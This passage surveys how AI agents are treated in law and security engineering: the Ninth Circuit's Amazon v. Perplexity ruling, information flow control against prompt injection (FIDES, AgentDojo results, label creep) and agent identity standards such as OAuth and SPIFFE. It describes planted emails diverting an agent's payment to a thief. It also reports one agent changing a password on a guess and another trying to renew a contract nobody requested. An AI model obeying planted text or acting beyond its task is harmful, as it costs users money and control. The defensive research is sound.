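On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers ever accessed Amazon's servers, and that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user who directed the Assistant. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers are not passive when they send the Assistant instructions. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could also say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then goes in. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

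The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. It reasoned that only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity does not access them directly. Perplexity does not access them through the Assistant either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The customer accesses Amazon with the tool's help. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that decision had focused on authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers.

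The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favor of the accused. The court said Amazon's reading of the statute could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

The court's answer resembles the channel model, but it covers much less. The judges decided who had accessed a computer by asking which machine communicated with Amazon's and who was using it. They did not have to decide whether the Assistant passed on the customer's wishes faithfully, and they acknowledged that the Assistant also depends on Perplexity's instructions. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for wrongful harm outside contract). So a customer may count as the person who accessed the store without being responsible for everything the Assistant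 did there.

The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built its product. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent that contacts a site directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently. That distinction is odd if the question is whose wishes a purchase expresses, because a customer could type the same request, and the same model could choose the same product, whether the browser ran on her laptop or in a data center.

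In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares the decision with two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the recordings themselves because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that, as Goldman reads the unclear facts, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them run it. Goldman thinks courts will now examine how much an agent's provider does for its users, and will treat the provider as the actor once it crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line."

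### Whether the agent must identify itself

Apart from the hacking law, Amazon regards a shopping agent as a separate visitor. It says that third-party applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to participate. Constantin reports that a spokesperson compared such applications to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. When Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, it argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" harm from rogue agents (petition quoted in MLex, 2026).

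The weaknesses of the channel model partly support this argument. If an agent may misread its user or follow a stranger's text, the shop has a legitimate reason to want to know when an agent is placing the order. It could then ask the customer to confirm a large purchase, or look for the same error in many accounts. The comparison with delivery apps is less convincing for Comet. A delivery app is a business that stands between the restaurant and the diner, while Comet's Assistant works in the browser of a customer who already has an Amazon account.

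The main reply is that an agent that must identify itself is easy to shut out. In Comet's case, the user-agent string would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant, and it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon's stated concerns about Muse include security and privacy. It also objects that agents bypass the personalization built into its shopping pages, but a customer might see avoiding that personalization as a benefit.

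The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported Perplexity, points to journalists and researchers who study online platforms with browser extensions and other automated tools. Many of these tools depend on users who volunteer access to their own accounts, and a platform under investigation would have an obvious motive to refuse the tools access. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

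A rule could require agents to identify themselves without letting sites refuse them for any reason. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agents should be presumed authorized, which could be combined with a duty of disclosure. The user-agent string would be a poor basis for such a rule because software can set it to anything, so a shop that refused every agent that identified itself would mostly exclude honest ones.

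The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on September 10, 2026, and left its August ruling in place. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The accusation could matter a lot because the August ruling depends on a particular account of how Comet works. Constantin says both the new complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law, not hacking law.

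The appeals court had said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through terms of service for its users. Amazon now tells people who send Muse there that continued access by an unauthorized agent violates its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed." Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. If the customer is the one who visits the store, then the customer also breaks its conditions by sending an agent.

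## The agent as a path for other people's data and instructions

An agent that carries Alice's orders to her bank also carries text from people she has never met, such as the emails it reads for her. Anything in those emails may affect what the agent does next. In this second sense of "channel," an agent is a path from everything that enters its context, including Alice's request, to whatever leaves it, such as a reply or a payment.

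*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that language models mix all their inputs, which makes it hard to separate information from different sources. Engineers who model an agent as a channel therefore usually assume that every input may have influenced every output. Before each action, they decide whether to let the least trustworthy input affect it. This method is called information flow control and is about fifty years old.

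### Labels and joins

Most access controls of the 1970s decided who could open a file but not where its contents could go afterwards. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) proposed a way to control that flow too. Her model gives each file, variable and user a security class, which engineers now usually call a label. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B.

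Information flows from one object to another whenever the information in the first affects the value of the second, even if nothing is copied. Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0". Someone who knows that b was not 0 beforehand can look at b afterwards and learn whether a is 0. She called this an implicit flow.

When a program combines two pieces of information, the result takes the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest class into which both may flow. For example, a result based on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. With a few further conditions, classes that combine in this way form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

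Denning's examples concern secrecy, but the same mathematics works for integrity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) expresses the two as questions: who may observe the data, and what sources influenced it? Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied both kinds of label to AI agents at Microsoft. Their joins work like this:

public ⊔ secret = secret

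trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The last line uses a finer secrecy label that lists a document's permitted readers. Only people who may read both sources may read a result based on both. A model's output takes the join of everything in its context:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

### Alice's invoice with labels

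With integrity labels, the diverted payment goes as follows:

1. Alice asks for this month's invoices to be paid. The harness labels her request trusted.
2. The mail tool returns the email that names account X. Anyone can write to Alice, so the harness labels the email untrusted.
3. The context now contains both, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
4. The model proposes to pay 480 euros into account X. The proposal takes the label of the context, which is untrusted.
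5. The payment tool accepts only trusted calls, so the harness refuses.

It makes no difference how persuasive the email was, because the check never looks at its wording.

Secrecy labels handle the case that the 1992 theory of authentication left out, where the email asks for copies of Alice's bank statements. Only Alice and her bank may read a message based on those statements, so the harness will not send it to a stranger.

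### Label creep

The same rule also blocks payment of every legitimate invoice. If Alice then asks the assistant to pay her rent in the same conversation, the harness blocks that too, although her landlord's account number has nothing to do with the email. This build-up of restrictive labels until a system can do little is called label creep. Denning described systems of the 1970s in which a label could only become more restrictive.

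Starting a new conversation clears the context, but an assistant with long-term memory may bring the label back with whatever it remembers. Another option is to divide the work among several agents so that only some handle restricted data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without running a language model. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls (20 in most experiments) and measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one.

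Direct links between agents reduced label creep because fewer intermediate agents picked up labels from data they were only passing on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the best possible layout. Adding more agents reduced the share further, but the number of links to monitor grew, in some layouts with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. No layout eliminated label creep, however, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to lower secrecy labels (declassification) and to turn untrusted data into trusted data (endorsement).

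### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, reduces label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. That model, the planner, chooses which tools to call. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Alice's request could then run like this:

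1. The planner asks for this month's invoices.
2. The harness stores the text of the email and shows the planner the name "email_1."
3. The planner asks a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to find the amount and the account number in email_1. The harness stores the answers as "amount_1" and "account_1," both untrusted.
4. The planner proposes to pay amount_1 into account_1.
5. The harness replaces the names with the stored values just before the call.

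The planner has not read the email, so its context is still trusted and the text in the email can't persuade it to call another tool. (CaMeL, a design that belongs with the component model, uses a similar separation.)

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted. Or it can ask the quarantined model a question with only a few permitted answers, such as whether an email contains a request for a meeting. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting free text, on the reasoning that one bit of influence is too little to carry an instruction. One bit can still help an attacker, such as a thief who only needs the model to answer yes when the planner asks whether an email is an invoice.

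### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment, using planted text written by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no label checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, though the benchmark's own scoring recorded a few successes that Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them. They labeled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark targets, so the labels were never wrong about where an attack could come from, an advantage that a company labeling its own data would not have.

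Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage they completed with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic, with label checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The first two rows show label creep. The loss was smallest in travel because many of the tools there may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data gets out. FIDES recovered much of the loss elsewhere, but in banking it still failed on more than 40% of the tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

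Both models are old, and a better planner would make fewer mistakes with variables, but it would still not be allowed to do the blocked tasks. The tested version of FIDES did not restrict the quarantined model to fixed answers, so these results don't show how much that technique would add.

### Whether the thief still gets paid

In the FIDES version of Alice's request, the planner makes a trusted call with an untrusted account number. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for sending money checks the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments, so the harness would pay 480 euros into account X. The email would determine where the money goes without giving the planner any instruction.

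Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that FIDES can enforce for messages, in which the recipient must come from a trusted source but the text may be untrusted. For payments, the harness could accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from a trusted source. This would block a payment to a thief's account, but also one to an honest supplier that has changed banks and emailed its new account number.

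*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tests a stricter rule. The system writes a complete plan before any tool runs, then rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach an action that requires trusted data. The paper's opening example is an agent that stores an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. No attack of the kind tested succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the drop to legitimate tasks that need outside data.

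Someone or something must therefore decide which outside data to accept. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) assigns this decision to ordinary software, which checks a proposed value against trusted records and releases it for one specific use. That would work for Alice's existing suppliers. The harness could also accept mail from senders that her mail server has authenticated. A supplier could then announce a new account, but so could the thief if he had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

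Another option is to ask Alice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies and lets it ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels that asks before every consequential action.

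These figures measure how often an agent would have to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person would recognize and stop an attack. Endorsement makes that assumption more important. If Alice endorses the invoice email because it looks normal, everything in it becomes trusted, including the account number and any instruction she missed. For payments, she would be safer approving the individual transfer, with the new account number displayed.

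### What the model gets right

Information flow control requires no theory of what the agent wants or understands. It works the same way whether a model was deceived or made a mistake, provided that the data have the right labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's attempts to use the method in products, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorized to see the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't go to Marco unless Alex approves. An ordinary permission check would have allowed the reply, because the agent may read Priya's email and may write to Marco.

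Labels also survive rewording. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the sales figures could miss a paraphrase or a coded reference. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) addresses this by giving its content checker every record the agent's message might derive from, so the checker doesn't have to rely on the message alone.

FIDES can still leak secrets because it tracks the data that goes into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent posts a public message only when Alice's balance is above 10,000 euros, the message reveals something about her balance even if its text is harmless. Costa and colleagues left out these leaks, which Denning called implicit flows, because blocking them would stop an agent from making almost any public change after it had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal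 language for agent programs, includes implicit flows in its guarantee and warns that the leaks can be made efficient.

The method is beginning to reach products. Microsoft describes experimental support for it in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and in Microsoft's own framework for building agents. GitHub's server can label material from public repositories untrusted and material from private ones trusted. This rule is convenient, but it can label outside text as trusted if someone has copied that text into a private repository.

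### Useful influence and harmful influence

An honest supplier's new account number and the thief's have the same label, because the label records only where information came from. Alice also needs to know whether it is true. Outside text can also distort a decision without containing any instruction, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. Someone who wants an agent to book a particular hotel might only have to write good reviews of it. The agent can't ignore the reviews, because Alice asked it to read them. She may even want it to follow outside instructions, such as those in a recipe.

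Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that no perfect filter for harmful influence is possible. They equate the problem with deciding whether an arbitrary input changes a program's intended behavior, which is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Because the result concerns all possible agents and inputs, it doesn't rule out useful checks in particular cases, such as a bookkeeper phoning a supplier to confirm a new account number.

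### Actions that no input asked for

Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trusted, so it adds no restriction to the join of the labels in its context. If everything in the context is trusted, so is everything the model produces. An agent that misunderstood Alice, or started a project of its own, would therefore have a trusted label on its actions as long as it had read nothing untrusted.

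This happened on a small scale in their tests. One task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so they were hidden in variables. Without looking at them, GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and it changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but the guess could have been wrong.

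Labeling the model untrusted would not solve this, because every output would then be untrusted and the agent could not take any consequential action. Secrecy labels still help because they restrict where data may go, whatever the reason for sending it. But they would not stop an agent from deleting Alice's files on its own initiative.

### Who answers for the flow

The labels can help with attribution. Costa and colleagues mention an integrity label that lists everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data. Joining two labels combines their lists. For the diverted payment, the list might contain Alice and her supplier. This is more than the bank learned from an order in Alice's name alone, but it shows only who could have influenced the payment. The list would be the same if the assistant had read the supplier's email but taken the account number from somewhere else. If the thief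 had used the supplier's mailbox, the list would not include the thief.

Who is answerable depends on decisions that the labels presuppose. Somebody decided that mail from known suppliers was trusted, or wrote a payment policy that ignored the label on the account number. Alice may have endorsed the email herself. The lattice determines what follows from each decision, but it has no rule for choosing which of these people should repay the 480 euros.

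## The agent as a principal with its own identity and delegated authority

A bank that receives a payment order from an AI agent needs to know which program sent the order and for whom. In the principal model, Alice's assistant has its own identifier and keys, and Alice gives it part of her authority. The bank can then identify both of them, as in the form "Agent for Alice" from the 1992 theory of authentication. Engineers mostly build this from two families of standards, OAuth for the delegation from Alice and workload identity to give the assistant a name and a way to prove it.

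### How Alice delegates without sharing her password

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a common form of it for agents that act for a user. For Alice, it works like this:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the bank's authorization server, which issues permissions.
2. Alice logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access that the assistant has requested.
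3. The server sends the assistant a code through her browser.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and proves its own identity in the same step.
5. The assistant sends the token to the bank's payment service with each order.

The server authenticates Alice in step 2 and the assistant in step 4. The assistant never receives her password.

A program that holds one token sometimes needs another, for instance to use a second service on Alice's behalf. Under RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for this, the program submits a subject token, which identifies Alice, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the new token names only Alice, from delegation, where it also names the program.

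An access token is often a short signed text made up of fields called claims. A delegation token for Alice's assistant could contain these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/agent/7f3a"
  },
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "scope": "invoices:pay:max-500-eur",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

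- The issuer ("iss") is the server that signed the token.
- The subject ("sub") is Alice, whose account and authority the assistant is using.
- The actor ("act") is the assistant.
- The audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token.
- The scope lists what the token permits. OAuth leaves the wording to the service, so the bank can define a scope with a 500-euro limit.
- The issue time ("iat") and expiry ("exp") count seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so this token works for five minutes, from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on December 5, 2026.

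Without the "act" claim, this would be an impersonation token, and the bank would record the payment as Alice's own.

Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in a different claim, "client_id," which already identifies the requesting application in OAuth tokens. With one assistant and one user, the bank gets the same information from either method. The "act" claim can also list earlier actors, which is useful when agents pass work to other agents.

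### From a request to a permission

The sample token limits the amount but not the payee, so it would not stop the diverted payment. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST recommends considering for agents, lets a program request permission to pay a specific amount to a specific account. If Alice's token specified her supplier's usual account, the bank would refuse to pay any other.

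But someone has to put the account number into the request. If the assistant requests its token after reading the email, it will ask for permission to pay the thief's account, and Alice will lose the money unless she notices the wrong number on the approval screen. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into permissions before the agent asks for a token. Their draft does not cover how to do that translation, which is the step where Alice's payment goes wrong.

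Kasselman and colleagues do have a rule about approvals in the middle of a task. If Alice clicks "confirm" in the assistant's own window, this does not count as authorization. The assistant has to get the approval from the authorization server, which could send a notification to her phone. Otherwise the bank would again be relying only on the agent's claim about what Alice wants. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this fits poorly with mid-task approvals.

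The identity company SpruceID told NIST that a request for extra permission should make sense out of context, so that someone can review it later. A useful request to Alice would show the new account number next to the one she paid last month.

### How a program proves its identity

In step 4, the assistant has to prove its identity. Many programs still do this with an API key, a fixed string that a developer copies into a configuration file. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such a key is another bearer credential, and it often stays valid for a long time.

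Workload identity replaces the fixed string. The charter reproduced in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose." The most established workload identity system is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, and the "act" claim in Alice's token contains one. The identifier's first part, "assistant.example," is the trust domain, the organization or system that vouches for the name. The rest identifies the workload within that domain.

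SPIFFE doesn't require a developer to give the program a secret in advance. A typical workload gets its credentials as follows:

1. The program starts.
2. A provisioning service gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on, which platform launched it, and sometimes a measurement of its software.
3. If the evidence satisfies the organization's policy, the service issues a credential that ties the identifier to a new cryptographic key.
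4. The program uses the key to prove to other services that the credential is its own.
5. Before the credential expires, the provisioning service checks the program again and issues a new one.

A thief who copies the credential but not the key gains nothing. (One SPIFFE format has no such key and works for anyone who holds it, so its short lifetime is the main protection.)

WIMSE, the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on workload identity, is developing a standard version of this model to work across different companies' systems. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, says the group's subject is the identity of the software making a call, "not the user behind it." The group had been revising its architecture document since April 2024, but none of its documents had become a standard by September 2026.

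### Withdrawing an agent's authority

If Alice changes her mind at 10:01, the token in the example remains valid until 10:05. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, because a credential that lasts minutes soon becomes useless. An agent can still send many payments in four minutes, so Kasselman and colleagues also describe signals that one service can send to others when a session ends or a risk increases. A service that receives such a signal must stop using any permission it has stored.

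OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies that deploy agents, distinguishes stopping an agent from revoking its authority. Terminating a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential does not stop work that has already begun. Alice would need to do both, and neither would recover the 480 euros once the bank had sent them. Separately from this work on agents, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September.

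### The harness as principal, the model as component

Kasselman and colleagues' draft combines OAuth and workload identity without adding new protocols. The WIMSE working group adopted the draft and, by September 9, 2026, had replaced it with a working-group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. "AIMS" stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for everything that issues, checks and withdraws an agent's identity.

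In the July 2026 version, the harness is the workload that gets the identifier. The language model is a separate service, and the harness authenticates to it much as it does to the payment service. This fits the rule against giving the model any credentials, since the credentials belong to the harness.

So the draft makes the harness the principal and leaves the model a component. This is practical because a harness runs on a known machine, can hold a key, and has code that people can inspect. But the evidence behind the identity then concerns the harness, which makes few of the decisions. For example, the model picks the account number in an order that the harness signs.

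The same division appears in the records. Kasselman and colleagues require logs to record at least the agent's identifier, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation. For the diverted payment, the assistant's operator could fill in every applicable field without recording which model chose the account or which email it had read. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of calls, which would lead an investigator to the email.

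### What kind of principal

Most organizations that have taken a position agree that an agent should not share its user's identity. They differ on what else it needs.

OpenAI advises companies to treat an agent as a "non-human principal" and not to confuse its identity with an employee's. A separate identity lets the company restrict the agent in ways suited to software. OpenAI illustrates the limits of identity with another invoice agent, which detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Its permissions cover the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

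OpenAI's guide states that "a runtime credential is not task authority" and proposes a token for each task, tied to both the running agent and the person who started the work. The agent exchanges this token for narrower credentials as it works. This would help with the subscription, but it would help Alice less, because paying the supplier's invoice is exactly the task she gave her assistant.

NIST's term for agents with identities of their own is "first-class entities." Its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is planning a project to demonstrate how existing standards could achieve this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public what the project should cover. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page,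 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the page's new term for AI.)

Alice's problem is outside the project's initial scope. Booth and colleagues limit that scope to agents inside organizations, where the organization controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A company can issue an identity to its own bookkeeping agent, but Alice's bank has to decide whether to accept an identity that someone else issued.

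To handle that kind of encounter, Tobin South and colleagues proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records that this user has authorized this agent within certain limits. A service that had never seen the agent could then check all three. They also proposed translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can review, the step that Kasselman and colleagues leave out. A rule such as "pay my usual suppliers" would still need a trustworthy list of Alice's suppliers.

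Others doubt that agents fit the existing categories at all. AEGIS Labs (2026), a small project that responded to NIST, argues for a third class of actor beside people and service accounts (the identities that companies give to ordinary software). In its view, an agent has a lasting identity but its purpose changes from task to task. Permissions based on a role are then either too broad to be safe or too narrow to be useful. AEGIS Labs would make each decision depend on the purpose as well:

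decision = f(identity, action, intent context)

The formula could block the subscription renewal if the system can reliably establish the agent's purpose. The obvious source is the agent, but a deceived agent will report the wrong purpose or, like Alice's assistant, an innocent one. The assistant's purpose was to pay an invoice, which is true of both the honest payment and the diverted one. A third class may still help administrators by giving agents their own default rules, but a well-designed token can already carry a task or purpose without one.

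### What an agent's identifier names

When a bank puts a person on its access list, it can take for granted that there is one of her and that she will still be the same person next week. Neither is certain for an AI agent. Booth and colleagues asked whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with each task, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. An identifier could refer to several parts of Alice's assistant:

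| The identifier names | A new identifier is due when | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer releases a new version | Many customers' assistants use the same weights |
| The instructions and tools | Anyone edits them | Small edits are frequent, and two customers can have identical setups |
| The memory | The assistant learns something | It changes constantly, and a copy has an equal claim to the name |
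| The session or task | Alice makes her next request | The bank can't build up a history of the assistant's behavior |
| The running process | The software restarts | One process may serve many users at once |

WIMSE's charter covers running instances and excludes static software identities, so its identifiers do not refer to the weights. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft for platforms that host many agents per customer, instead defines an agent as a hosted workload with its own identifier, context and configuration, which may last for weeks or months. (Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and does not represent the company's position.) The identifier is a meaningless string that the platform never changes or gives to another agent.

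Carleton's identifier, like a customer number, refers to an entry in the platform's records that can outlast any particular model, prompt or process. The agents don't have individual credentials. The platform signs a short statement for each agent, so in the terms of the 1992 theory, the bank would receive "Platform says Agent says" and would depend on the platform to keep its agents apart.

OpenAI's guide recommends treating an agent's identity as a combination of a bill of materials, which lists the software, and identifiers for the running program, the task and often the client and session. Maintaining all of these is more work, but people need different parts for different purposes. A bank deciding whether to approve a payment mostly needs the task and the user, while an investigator looking for a faulty model needs the bill of materials.

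#### A different model under the same identifier

Suppose Alice approves the assistant on Monday, and on Thursday the company behind it switches to a cheaper model that follows planted instructions more often. The harness is still the same service, so it keeps its identifier and the bank keeps accepting its tokens. Alice's approval now covers a model that the assistant wasn't using when she approved it. A human bookkeeper can also become careless without changing her name, but anyone who replaced her would get a new login.

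The provisioning service could detect the change if it measured the software. Kasselman and colleagues allow such measurements to affect whether a program gets a credential, but do not require any particular check. The model may also run on another company's servers, in which case measuring the harness's machine would not cover it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which each agent gets a short-lived identity bound to evidence such as the signature of its current code and model, and services check that evidence at every critical operation. The bank would then learn about the new model before the next payment and have to decide how to respond. If every update required Alice's approval again, her invoices might go unpaid while she ignored the notices. If the bank accepted every properly signed update, the check would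 do little more than add a log entry, though that entry could help an investigator find out which model chose the wrong account.

#### A thousand copies

The company could run a thousand instances of Alice's assistant at once. If they share a credential, the bank can't tell which instance sent an order. Carleton reports that platforms often end up with shared credentials because the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials for it at other companies' services.

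Giving each copy its own identifier solves that problem but creates others. If the bank allowed each agent to spend 2,000 euros a day, a thousand copies could spend 2 million euros of Alice's money daily. The bank should instead count all their payments against the subject of their tokens, which is always Alice. Rules that require two agents to agree have a similar weakness, because two copies would count as two agents but may misread the same email in the same way.

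In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to appear to be many parties. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes preventing such attacks by anchoring each identity in hardware, which is harder to multiply than software. Tying identity to hardware is awkward for agents, though, because a thousand of them can share a server and one agent can move between servers during a task.

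#### An agent that lives four minutes

An assistant that starts when Alice asks for her invoices to be paid might shut down four minutes later, too soon for anyone to register it with the bank by hand. In Carleton's design, an administrator approves the platform once. The service must then accept agents it has never seen, and their permissions depend on properties that the platform asserts, such as a group or role.

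To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. Any access the agent still has lasts until its last statement and last access token expire. The example statement in Carleton's draft is valid for five minutes, so one issued at the start would still be valid a minute after this agent ended. Carleton notes that there is no signal yet for informing the service that an agent has retired permanently.

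Alice might not discover the missing payment until her supplier sends a reminder. By then, the agent identified in the bank's log will have finished its four-minute run weeks earlier. Because the platform never reuses identifiers, the one in the log still refers only to that agent, and an investigator can look up what it read and did if someone kept the logs. The investigator can't rely on running the same model again on the same emails, because it might produce a different payment.

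### Whether a principal must be able to answer for its actions

Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a principal as the unit of accountability suggests an argument against giving agents independent identities:

1. A principal is the unit of accountability.
2. To be accountable, an entity must be able to pay for what it did or be open to sanctions.
3. An AI agent owns nothing and can't be sanctioned in any way that matters.
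4. So an agent can be a principal only if its identity is bound to a person or organization that can answer for it.

The second line requires more of a principal than computer security ever has. Saltzer and Schroeder used "accountability" to mean something close to attribution, and companies have long given accounts to backup programs and mail servers without expecting them to pay damages. The third line is mostly right. An operator can revoke an agent's credentials, which resembles dismissal but works by removing access, whether or not the agent minds.

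Attribution is useful even when the agent can't suffer consequences. If Alice tells the bank that she never typed the order, the "act" claim supports her. The company can look for other payments the same agent made that day. The bank can suspend the assistant while Alice continues to pay bills herself, whereas if the agent impersonated her, the bank could only suspend Alice.

A better reason to bind agents to people or organizations is that new identifiers are easy to create. If the bank blocks one agent, a platform like Carleton's can create another with the same model, instructions and fault, and the bank will accept it as a new agent. A block has lasting effect only if the bank can extend it to someone who is harder to replace, such as the platform or its customer. So the argument's conclusion is still reasonably good practical advice, even for someone who only wants to prevent the next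 bad payment.

Some agents' tokens don't name a user. For example, an agent that checks a company's accounts every night acts on its own behalf in OAuth terms, so it is the subject of its token. In Carleton's design, the platform must use a separate issuer for each customer, so an investigator can trace a token to the company. To identify who is responsible within the company, OpenAI's guide recommends an inventory that lists an accountable owner for every deployment. The inventory is only useful if someone updates it when an owner changes jobs.

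Binding every agent to a person could also reveal people's identities unnecessarily. Alice's bank has to know who she is, but a news site that her assistant reads for her doesn't. Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens with as little personal information as possible. Where feasible, they prefer tokens that the receiving service can't read and has to check with the issuer. The issuer could know Alice's identity and reveal it only to services that need it.

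It is less clear which person or organization the identity should lead to. NIST would bind an agent to whoever operates it. AEGIS Labs places accountability on whoever delegated the authority, and OpenAI on the person or organization that deployed the agent. Inside one company, the operator, delegator and deployer are usually the same organization. In Alice's case, she delegated the authority, but the company that sold her the assistant deploys and operates it. The sample token identifies both, with Alice as the subject and the company's domain in the assistant's identifier, but neither entry commits anyone to repaying the 480 euros.

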